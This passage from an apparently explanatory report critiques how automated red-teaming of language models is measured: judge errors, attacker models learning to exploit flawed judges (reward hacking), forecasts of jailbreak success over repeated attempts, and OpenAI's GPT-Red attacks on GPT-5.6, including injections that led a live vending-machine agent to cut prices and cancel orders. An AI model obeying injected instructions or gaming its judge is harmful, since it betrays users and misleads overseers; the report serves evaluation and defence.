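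Training has this effect because it rewards false positives and real successes equally. It can reinforce a false positive more strongly when real successes are scarce. In the earlier example of group relative policy optimisation, eight of 16 attempts succeeded, and each success had an advantage of +1. If the only reported success had been a false positive, its advantage would have been about +3.9. Real successes will often be scarce when an attacker trains against a well-defended target.

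Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this kind of selection on maths problems, using a judge's verdict as the only reward. Before training, they measured how often a small model produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted each kind. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 runs, and every time it began with the kind of answer with the highest product of these two rates. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those 12 runs. The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare.

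However, a model doesn't always learn to exploit a flaw in its judge. Lyu and colleagues had first taught the model to produce worthless answers occasionally, because it hardly ever did so unprompted. In runs without this preparation, the model didn't exploit the flaw within 300 updates. How consistently the judge makes a mistake also matters. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of similar research, describes a model whose share of correct first answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the judge wrongly rewarded a particular word. When a false positive occurred only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

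There is less published evidence from red teaming itself. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The researchers checked early results by hand and found that the rewards could overstate the number of real breaches. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes credited an attack with breaking one policy when the reply had broken a different one or none. They caution that such an error doesn't prove the attacker learned to exploit the judge.

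Training can also make false negatives worse. If the judge can't recognise a certain kind of violation, attacks that cause it earn no reward, and the attacker learns to use them less. The report can then contain many false successes and omit a real weakness that the attacker found early in training and stopped exploiting.

### A second judge

Nguyen and colleagues recommend scoring the final results with a judge that wasn't used in training, so that the attacker has had no chance to learn that judge's mistakes. Padmakumar and colleagues did this for their held-out goals, using Garak's detectors. Such a judge can still be inaccurate, as Erez and colleagues found with many of Garak's default judges.

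Different judges also make some of the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on replies that all the others had misjudged. In the same study, judges could agree almost unanimously and still contradict the human labels. Erez and colleagues had three language models vote on each reply, and the majority verdict was slightly less accurate than the best of the three alone.

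Suppose the firm in the invented report gave its 25 reported successes to a second judge that was right about 57% of the real ones and 57% of the false ones. About 12 would remain, and the firm would have discarded about four of the 10 real successes. The report would look more rigorous, but the share of its reported successes that were real would have risen only from 40% to about half.

*ATTCK-R* notes that a judge's errors during a conversation affect what the attacker tries next. A better judge can correct the verdicts on existing attempts, but to find out what else the attacker would have tried, the tester would have to run the attacks again, using the better judge during the conversations.

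### Human review

People could read all 25 flagged replies in the invented report in an afternoon and remove the false positives. Missed successes are much harder to find, because they are among the 4,975 attempts that the judge counted as failures. If a reviewer read 100 of these at random and found no successes, the upper limit on the share of missed successes would be 3% at 95% confidence, or about 150 attempts. To lower that limit to 10 attempts, the reviewer would have to read about 1,500 replies and find no successes.

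Reviewers need an agreed standard as well. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't have worked. Nguyen and colleagues' rubric measures how specific and convincing a reply is, so a vague attempt to help could count as a success in the first study and a failure in the second.

Testers who use human labels to improve a judge need new labels to measure its accuracy. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of agents that improve themselves, a judge tuned on a small set of examples matched human labels 80% of the time on that set but 51.9% on the full suite. If the attacker was trained, the new labels should cover replies from its final attempts, because replies collected before training may not include the kinds it has learned to produce.

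### Checks of real outcomes

When the target is an agent, a tester can often check what the agent did instead of asking a judge to interpret its reply. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), the judge bases its verdict on the record of the agent's actions and the state of its environment afterwards. For the shop's assistant, the tester could create a fictional customer with a unique address and search every outgoing message for that address. If the assistant only claimed to have disclosed it, the attack would count as a failure.

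Such checks can fail if they measure only part of the outcome. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the attacker must get a piece of personal information past a detector. If the attacker leaves the information out, the detector finds nothing, which looks like a success. The test therefore counts an attack as successful only if the information is present. But checking for an exact match can reject valid attacks that write the information in unusual characters.

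Reports should count technical faults, such as empty replies and unreadable verdicts, separately from failed attacks, because counting them as failures understates the success rate. If 1,000 of the 5,000 attempts in the invented report had ended in such faults, the 25 successes would be 0.5% of all attempts but 0.63% of the valid ones. Liu and colleagues never count these faults as successes, and they exclude the affected attempts from training.

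Outcome checks work best for prompt injections, where success usually leaves a trace such as a sent message or a deleted file. In most jailbreaks, the harmful outcome is the text of the reply, so a person or a model still has to judge whether it would help someone cause harm.

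## Experiments on repeated attempts and forecasts to larger scale

Repeating the same request can be enough to get past a refusal. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, the success rate, as scored by the rubric-based judge, rose from zero with one response to 50% with 100. A test with ten attempts per goal therefore does not measure what an attacker could do with a thousand. Measuring that directly is expensive, so researchers have tried to forecast it from smaller tests.

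### Goals of unequal difficulty

The simplest forecast of the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the average success rate per attempt. This assumes that every goal is equally hard. Suppose instead that an attacker succeeds on 20% of its attempts at half the goals and never succeeds at the other half. Its average rate is 10%, so the formula predicts that it will achieve 65% of the goals with ten attempts at each. The true figure is 45%, and no number of attempts could raise it above 50%.

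The error is always in this direction when attempts on each goal are independent. The share of goals that survive *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ over the goals, where *pᵢ* is the success rate on goal *i*. Because (1 − *p*)ᵏ curves upwards as *p* varies, its average is never smaller than its value at the average *p*. The formula therefore predicts too few surviving goals and overestimates ASR@*k*, unless the goals are equally hard.

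Attempts may also depend on one another. An attacker that learns from the target's replies may do better on its fiftieth attempt than on its first, while one that keeps varying a failed idea gains little from more attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that Gray Swan's attacker Shade deliberately explores many unproductive paths, so a low success rate per attempt doesn't mean that a target is hard to break. Attempts on the Beam model rarely succeeded in any area, but Shade eventually broke most scenarios in cyber misuse, influence operations, general harmful content and indirect prompt injection, and fewer than half in biology and chemistry.

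### Claude Opus 4.5 at one, ten and 100 attempts

In November 2025, Anthropic published a chart of how often prompt injections succeeded against five models, all since superseded. Simon Willison transcribed the figures on his blog. The table compares them with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate.

| Model, with thinking | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Formula for 10 | 100 attempts | Formula for 100 |
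|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | Over 99.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | Over 99.9% |

For Opus 4.5, the formula is only a few points too high at ten attempts, but 36 points too high at 100. This could be because some goals are harder to achieve than others. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the goals and no chance on the rest, the success rates at one, ten and 100 attempts would be about 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as published, and further attempts would achieve no more goals. The published rates would also fit if each attempt on the remaining goals had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, which would change the rates up to 100 attempts by less than half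 a point. In that case, 10,000 attempts would achieve 86% of the goals.

The number of attempts also affects how large Opus 4.5's advantage looks. The success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro was 2.7 times the rate for Opus 4.5 at one attempt, but 1.5 times at 100 attempts.

News reports disagree about what the test involved. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the figures to a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, which fits the chart's title. VentureBeat attributes them to adaptive attacks in coding. VentureBeat probably mixed up the two tests, because its article also gives 4.7% as Opus 4.5's score on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 covers that benchmark, which concerns tool use, separately from its tests of adaptive attackers in coding. The chart's labels refer to "queries" but don't show whether later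 ones built on earlier failures. If they did, the formula's assumption of independent attempts wouldn't hold.

Attacks succeed much less often against newer models on a different benchmark, but the formula still overestimates the success rate over repeated attempts. According to a passage quoted by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The formula predicts 3.0% for 15 attempts. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%, and the formula predicts 7.2% for 15 attempts.

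The growth in success rate over repeated attempts also differs between settings. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment never succeeded, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. A growth curve measured in one setting therefore can't be used to forecast results in another.

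### The Beta-Binomial forecast

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each goal its own success probability and assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average probability is α/(α + β). A small α means that many goals have probabilities close to zero.

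On the first attempt, the average chance of failure is β/(α + β). Goals that survive an attempt tend to be the harder ones, so the next failure is more likely. By Bayes' rule, after *j* failures the chance that the next attempt also fails is (β + *j*)/(α + β + *j*), which approaches 1 as *j* grows. Multiplying these chances for *N* attempts gives the share of goals still unbroken, so

ASR@*N* = 1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + *N* − 1)/(α + β + *N* − 1)]

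For large *N*, this is close to

ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − *C* × *N*⁻ᵅ

where *C* depends only on α and β. Ten times as many attempts therefore multiply the share of unbroken goals by 10⁻ᵅ. If α is 0.4, 40% of the surviving goals survive the longer attack as well. If α is 0.1, 79% do.

To estimate α and β, Feng and colleagues count the successes on each goal in *n* attempts and find the values that make those counts most probable. This is the Beta-Binomial step, since the binomial distribution describes how many successes a goal with a given probability will produce. They then start the forecast from the success rate already measured:

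ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)ᵅ

For example, if 100 attempts broke 60% of the goals and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

They tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three attackers, two targets and two judges. For each combination, they used 100 attempts per goal to forecast the success rate after 1,000, then compared the forecast with the measured rate. The simpler forecast in the table below applies the formula to each goal separately, using the observed success rate as if it were the true rate. It treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable, so it tends to underestimate the success rate after 1,000. The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini and one of the judges.

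| Attacker | Measured at 1,000 attempts | Beta-Binomial forecast | Simpler forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, trained to add text to the request | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Random changes to the request's spelling | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1, a trained reasoning model | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97.5% |

Across the 12 combinations, the Beta-Binomial forecast was wrong by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler forecast. It understated the risk in nine of the 12, by up to six points. Even with data from only 40 of the goals, its average error was 2.9 points.

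Feng and colleagues also used the method to predict, from 200 attempts per goal, how many attempts each of three attacks would need to break 95% of the goals. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

These are good results for a tenfold forecast, but every attack in the main experiment eventually broke at least 72% of the goals. A deployer is more likely to have a report in which the attacks failed on most goals. In that case, the shape of the distribution near zero matters most, and the data provide the least information about it. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker that learns during the campaign.

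The Beta assumption failed when Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, fitted their own variant of the model to an attack that nearly always worked on some goals and rarely or never on others. The fitted curve gave a success rate of 55.3% at 100 attempts, where they had measured 67.0%. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the long-range curve more broadly. It argues that success rates don't follow a clean power law such as *N*⁻ᵅ, and that their departure from one at high numbers of attempts is consistent with the limited size of the datasets. A finite list has a hardest goal, and if even that goal can be broken, the number of unbroken goals eventually falls faster than a power law predicts. If some goals can never be broken, the power law would eventually predict too few unbroken goals instead.

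### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

Success rates rise faster for some attacks than for others over repeated attempts, so the best attack at one attempt may not be the best at a hundred. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had a higher success rate than random spelling changes on single attempts, but the spelling changes had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. A report that compares attacks only on single attempts could lead a company to prepare for the wrong attack.

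Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal between two attacks on Vicuna, one of their small models. DeepInception places the request in a layered fictional scenario, and the other attack repeatedly rewords it. DeepInception scored 32% with one response per goal, while rewording scored 64% with up to 25. With at most five responses each, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewording fell to 16%.

The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Rewording had also gone from five separate searches to one, so it had fewer starting points as well as fewer chances. The test used only 50 goals, and the researchers didn't repeat it to see how much the scores vary by chance. DeepInception's gain is easier to interpret because it came from asking for more responses to the same prompts. If all goals were equally hard, five responses would have raised its score from 32% to about 85%. It rose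 only to 66%, which is further evidence that some goals are harder than others.

### Attacks that work once

ASR@*k* counts a goal as broken after one success, even if the same attack would fail on the next nine tries. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, tested four attack methods on five open-weight models with one to 70 billion parameters. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict ten times in a row. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with requiring a single harmful verdict, with one method's rate falling from 96% to 80%.

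The judge's inconsistency caused the whole drop, so the drop is weaker evidence about the attacks than it first appears. When Monteuuis and colleagues removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, requiring ten verdicts gave the same success rate as requiring one. A judge that flags a borderline reply half the time would flag it ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries, however the target behaves.

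Another, stricter search kept an attack only if it succeeded ten times in a row against the target. This raised the final success rate under the ten-verdict rule by 12 to 30 percentage points. The stricter search comes closer to measuring whether an attack is reliable because it tests the target's replies as well as the judge's verdicts. However, some of the experiments used only ten requests, so a single changed result would move the rate by ten points.

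A method that works one time in ten will usually succeed within 10 or 20 attempts, so reliability matters little to an attacker who can keep trying against one assistant, but much more to one who has only one chance with each.

In the invented report, at least 15 of the 20 broken goals had exactly one success in ten attempts. For such a goal, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%, so the firm can hardly tell a rare accident from a serious weakness. It could learn more by sending each successful attack another 20 times and having people check the replies. If all 20 failed, the upper limit on that attack's success rate would be 14%.

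### Forecasts from the invented report

The 480 unbroken goals are harder to interpret. By the same calculation as for a clean result, ten failures on one goal are consistent with a success rate of up to 26% per attempt. Such a high rate is unlikely for any given goal, because the attacker would have broken far more than 20 goals if many had rates near 26%. But on a goal with a 1% rate, ten attempts would all fail 90% of the time, and an attacker with a few hundred attempts would probably break that goal.

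The company's forecast depends on its assumption about how difficulty varies. The table gives four possibilities. All four assume that 16 goals had one success, three had two and one had three, which fits the report's totals.

| Assumption | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal yields to 0.5% of attempts | 4.9% | 9.5% | 39% | 99% |
| Success rates follow a Beta distribution, with α about 0.09 | 4.0% | 6.7% | 16% | 31% |
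| A tenth of goals yield to 5% of attempts, the rest never | 4.0% | 6.4% | 10% | 10% |
| Each goal keeps its observed rate | 2.8% | 3.6% | 4% | 4% |

The company can discard the first row, because 25 successes spread at random over equally hard goals would usually have landed on 24 or 25 of them, not 20. It can also discard the last row, which treats every unbroken goal as unbreakable and gives a figure below the 4% already measured. The two middle rows fit the totals equally well and nearly agree at 20 attempts, but they differ threefold at 1,000. The company could tell them apart by making 100 attempts on each of the 500 goals, which would break about 80 goals in one case and 50 in the other.

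For fewer attempts than the firm made, the company needs no assumption about how difficulty varies. If a goal had *c* successes in *n* interchangeable attempts, the chance that a random selection of *k* of them includes a success is

1 − (ways to choose *k* from the *n* − *c* failures) / (ways to choose *k* from all *n* attempts)

Averaged over the goals, this predicts that five attempts would break about 11 of the 500. The totals aren't enough, so the company would have to ask the firm for the counts on each goal.

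A short forecast beyond the tested range is also useful. If the company's product locks an account after 20 suspicious requests, the estimates in the two middle rows imply that an attacker could break between 6% and 7% of goals from one account. That figure doesn't apply if the attacker can open new accounts. A forecast for 100 attempts extrapolates by the same factor as the one Feng and colleagues tested, and the company should treat it as a range. The figures for 1,000 attempts depend too much on the assumption to support a decision.

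The judge's false positives also accumulate over a long attack. At a rate of 0.3% per attempt, independent errors alone would make the attack appear to succeed on 95% of goals after 1,000 attempts at each.

Even an accurate forecast applies only to the same attacker, target, judge and kind of goals. Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted values of α and β are properties of the particular test, and their results show how much the attacker matters. ADV-LLM broke 75.2% of the goals against GPT-4.1-mini after 1,000 attempts, within one percentage point of their forecast. Jailbreak-R1 broke 83.7% in 20 attempts against the same target, with the same goals and judge.

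## One developer's report in detail: GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

A low attack success rate is harder to interpret when the attacker also supplied training data for the target. OpenAI used its attacker model GPT-Red both to train and to test GPT-5.6, a family of models released in July 2026 that consists of the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. A company deciding whether to build on one of these models can consult the paper by Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI's shorter announcement of GPT-Red, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

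### Self-play

OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. It used self-play, in which an attacker and its targets train by competing with each other. Each round starts with an ordinary task for a target, such as researching a question on the web, and a point in that task where outside text could reach the target. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the target to send private data to an outside address. It can try attacks on the target through a software tool, read the results and revise. It submits one final attack when it stops revising or runs out of time.

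The training system discards the trial attacks, checks that the final one is valid, inserts it into the task and lets the target continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the target earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. A target rewarded only for resisting could learn to ignore everything it reads, which would make it useless as an assistant.

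Wallace and colleagues tested an attacker that had received instructions but no attack training. With the same number of queries to the target, it succeeded more often when it revised its attacks in sequence than when it made independent attempts, and the advantage was greatest with many queries. Forecasts that assume independent attempts therefore don't apply to an attacker that revises its attacks, as GPT-Red does.

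### What the attacker could change and see

GPT-Red could alter either one tool response, such as a single search result or e-mail, or a small set of unimportant files. It couldn't alter the user's instruction files or how a tool worked. Some tasks also limited the length or format of the attack. When GPT-Red replaced an image, the new one had to preserve the facts the user needed.

Code and language-model judges enforced these rules, and an invalid attack earned no reward. In the jailbreak tasks, the checks also rejected requests that already contained the forbidden material and asked only for a translation or similar change, since the reply would give the user nothing new. The researchers considered the checks highly effective based on a qualitative assessment. An error rate would be more useful to a deployer, because the checks can count invalid attacks as successes or reject valid attacks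 that worked.

GPT-Red had more information about its target than most outsiders would. It was usually shown the user's latest message and the text it was about to replace. It could query the target a limited number of times, was sometimes shown everything the target did after the attack, and was often given the probabilities the target had assigned to its words. Someone who hides an instruction in a public web page wouldn't normally know what a particular victim had asked. This extra information makes a low success rate more reassuring. However, GPT-Red was limited to one tool response, which makes a low rate less reassuring because an attacker could spread an attack on the shop's assistant over several e-mails.

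### Training against one target and against several

In preliminary experiments with a single target, attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the same, as did Tava. OpenAI's earlier *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* similarly notes that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work.

Wallace and colleagues reduced the repetition by training the attacker against many targets, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack. The attacker can then get more reward by finding each target's particular weakness than by relying on one strategy. Training the targets as well seems to have helped. When the targets didn't learn, attackers did better against the target they had trained on but worse against others, and they were more likely to repeat themselves.

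In an early run, the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed models to see whether it adapted to its targets. They then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests that the attacker hadn't just found one strategy that worked on every model.

The transfer test is weaker evidence that the strategies were diverse. Two attacks can use the same strategy and still fail to transfer if the wording of each works on only one model. Running the same test on an attacker trained against a single target would have provided a comparison. For the finished GPT-Red, the researchers report strong diversity after reading its attacks, but reading a sample can't show how many strategies the attacker missed.

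### GPT-Red compared with GPT-5.5 and people

OpenAI had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%.

Part of this gap comes from GPT-Red's ability to try attacks before submitting one. GPT-5.5, with no attack training, roughly matched the human testers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better once it could query the target through the same tool as GPT-Red. Training helped further, since GPT-Red had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries. GPT-Red also tended to make more queries.

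Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people overall, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The comparison couldn't test whether people can find new scenarios, because the scenarios were set in advance.

A smaller comparison used ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, with three runs for each attacker. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to solve harder ones. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the difference precisely, but the result suggests that training mattered most where attacks were hard to find.

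OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against a working product, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the live agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and tests of new safeguards were under way when it announced the result. The result shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work outside it, but three successes against one product don't give a success rate for other products.

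### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.6

OpenAI included prompt injections written by GPT-Red in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. Earlier models had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

Wallace and colleagues tried each of GPT-Red's attacks several times against a model and calculated its average success rate. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also withheld from training one dataset in each area of work, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, where a model uses tools to work on software.

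The table combines results from the paper and the announcement. A "no" in the third column means the attacks already existed and the researchers replayed them against GPT-5.6.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Could the attacker query GPT-5.6? | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injections | GPT-Red | Yes | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red | Yes | Under 4% |
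| Direct injections that imitate the target's own reasoning | A specialised trained attacker | No | 4.1% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and areas of work | Automated attackers | No | Between 11% and 50% |
| Earlier attacks from the competition | People | No | None, after one corrected grade |

Most of the variation probably comes from which attacks each test included. The first two rows average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including weak ones. The fourth row includes attacks that the researchers kept because they had worked well before, and GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these sets. MIT Technology Review gives a similarly selective figure, reporting that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5 and less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6. A deployer who saw only the 0.05% figure might not realise that an attacker with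 a collection of strong attacks could do far better.

The system card also reports results for known prompt injections. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both resisted all of those that arrived through connectors, which link the model to services such as e-mail, so that test can no longer distinguish between the two models. Sol resisted 91.0% of stronger attacks through search and other tools, compared with 69.7% for GPT-5.4.

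GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the competition's scenarios against GPT-5.1, but its success rate of under 4% against GPT-5.6 is an average over attempts, so the two figures can't be compared directly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives more precise averages for indirect injections, from an August update to the system card: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. If an attacker made ten independent attempts in each scenario with an average success rate of 3.77%, it would succeed at least once in between about 4% and 32% of the scenarios. The lower figure applies if all the successes fall in a few scenarios where every attempt succeeds, and the upper one if every scenario is equally hard.

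As TechRepublic points out, these averages are not the probability of a breach in a deployed product. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios without system-level protections, so the rate is probably higher than a real attacker would achieve against a protected product. The researchers also ran the models at roughly their high reasoning setting. A company that chooses a lower setting to save money would have to test that configuration itself.

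Readers also need to know which version of the model OpenAI tested, because in August OpenAI put a new version of Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in its coding product. *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), OpenAI's card for the new version, reports only one prompt-injection result, from the connector test that older models had already passed.

### Training and testing with the same attacker

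GPT-Red's low success rate against GPT-5.6 has two possible explanations. GPT-5.6 may have become better at recognising instructions it shouldn't follow, whoever wrote them, or it may have learned to recognise the kind of attacks GPT-Red writes. Suppose a reader expects a 90% chance that GPT-Red's success rate would be below 4% if the first explanation were right, and an 80% chance if only the second were. By Bayes' rule, a rate below 4% would multiply the odds in favour of the first explanation by only about 1.1.

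GPT-Red's success against GPT-5.1 is a positive control. It shows that GPT-Red can find weaknesses in a model that hadn't trained on its attacks, but not whether it would find the weaknesses that remain after such training. To detect overfitting, a tester would need a different control, a model that has trained on GPT-Red's attacks but still has known weaknesses of another kind. For example, if an attacker relies on fiction, training a target on those attacks can lower the attacker's success rate and leave the target just as vulnerable to claims of authority.

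Wallace and colleagues raise the same concern about older methods, arguing that models can quickly overfit to the attack patterns in limited training datasets and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. GPT-Red supplies many more attacks, which should reduce the problem, but they all come from one attacker and its precursors.

The researchers' own training experiments show that a low attack success rate can be temporary. In smaller self-play runs, the attacker's success rate dipped when the target learned to resist its current strategy, and the attacker then moved on to new ones. A test during a dip would have made the target look much safer than it proved to be a little later. The researchers also paired attackers and targets from different stages of training, and later attackers were almost always better at breaking the target, whichever version they faced. GPT-5.6 trained last, learning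 from GPT-Red's attacks after GPT-Red had finished training. GPT-Red could still revise its attacks during the test, but its weights no longer changed.

This order also affects comparisons with earlier models. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and so had a chance to learn their weaknesses, as Shade did with earlier Claude models. It didn't train against GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Both facts would make GPT-5.6 look more robust than GPT-5.5, even if both were equally vulnerable to a new attacker.

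The held-out tests address part of this objection. Results on the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks show that training on weak attacks gave GPT-5.6 some resistance to strong ones, though the same attacker wrote both. The withheld datasets and the coding tasks are more informative, because GPT-5.6 couldn't have passed those tests by learning the details of particular tasks. It resisted more than 50% of the attacks there, which is good evidence that the training carried over to new work, but in at least one set close to half of the attacks may have succeeded. Wallace and colleagues warn that unclear tasks and grading errors prevent any model from scoring 100% on some tests, so fewer attacks may have succeeded than the scores suggest.

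The competition attacks answer the objection more directly because people wrote them. The final grades, including one that a human reviewer corrected, show that GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, so its resistance isn't limited to text that GPT-Red wrote. But these attacks date from 2025 and were meant to break older models, and nobody revised them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded. The paper also doesn't give the number of attacks next to the result, so a reader can't calculate an upper limit on the success rate from that result. The correction removed one false success, but the judge may have missed real ones.

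None of these tests used an attacker that was both new to GPT-5.6 and able to adapt to it. OpenAI could train one against the finished model, preferably from a different starting model and without GPT-Red's attacks as examples. A low success rate for that attacker would be much stronger evidence that GPT-5.6 resists attacks in general. OpenAI intends to train stronger versions of GPT-Red against its more robust models. This could provide such a test if the company publishes the new attacker's results against GPT-5.6 before it retrains the model.

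Attackers without OpenAI's computing power may also be able to find GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI regards the attack that imitates a target's reasoning as one of GPT-Red's discoveries, but according to MIT Technology Review, researchers outside the company came up with a very similar attack at around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a red-teaming competition. The coincidence is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that GPT-Red finds at least some of the attacks that people find. It also suggests that people could find the ones GPT-Red misses, and OpenAI says they still do.

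### Successes that came from ambiguous grading

Some of the successful attacks that Wallace and colleagues publish as examples wouldn't worry most deployers. In one direct-injection test, the product developer's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker got the target to reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the characters as banned symbols. Wallace and colleagues call such ambiguous cases "common tricks that our attacker models exploit".

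In another example, the target had to produce valid code in a certain format, and the attacker asked for a structure nested so deeply that language models tend to miscount its levels. A target that fails this test has made a mistake on a hard task, but it hasn't obeyed the attacker over the product's developer.

Successes like these inflate the reported rate, which can make a model look less secure than it is. If training penalises the target each time a flawed check counts a violation, the target may also learn to satisfy the check, for instance by avoiding Chinese even where the developer would have been happy with a reply containing it.

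OpenAI uses a collection of these attacks as one of its tests of GPT-5.6's resistance to direct injections. A higher score on that collection shows that the model handles more odd cases in a way the grader marks as correct. It is weak evidence about the danger most companies worry about, that someone will use the model to steal data or misuse an account.

### Refusals and tests by outsiders

A deployer can't use the prompt-injection results as evidence that GPT-5.6 refuses harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and image-based attacks. The tasks also differ, since resisting an injection depends on whose instruction it is, while resisting a jailbreak depends on whether the request is harmful.

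OpenAI's system card supports this. In a test of multi-turn jailbreaks, run without the product's other safeguards, Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this test "directional rather than definitive" because it is still revising the method. Refusals changed in different directions depending on the subject. On the most serious biology prompts, unsafe replies rose from 4.2% for GPT-5.5 to 5.7% for Sol, while needless refusals of harmless biology requests fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. On cybersecurity prompts from real use, unsafe replies fell from 7.2% to 1.9%.

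OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work unchanged on many forbidden requests. The search targeted the model together with its safeguards. With the best jailbreak found, the model at first solved 10.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it solved none with the same jailbreak. This shows that OpenAI had dealt with that jailbreak, but it doesn't show how many others remained.

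Four outside firms tested the safeguards for more than a month using human and automated methods, and OpenAI says it addressed all their findings before launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers had information that real attackers wouldn't have, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and immediate feedback from the classifiers.

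These outside tests concerned jailbreaks, so they neither confirm nor contradict GPT-Red's results on prompt injection. TechRepublic notes that those results came from OpenAI's own framework and that independent testers still need to examine how well the results carry over to other applications. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the UK institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

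## How automated attackers compare with human testers

OpenAI's attacker model GPT-Red broke 84% of scenarios in a test where people had broken 13%. In a study a year earlier, people collectively broke every scenario, while an automated attacker broke 69%. The two studies used different attackers and targets, and such results also depend on how many people took part, how skilled they were and how the researchers counted their attempts.

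### Two public competitions

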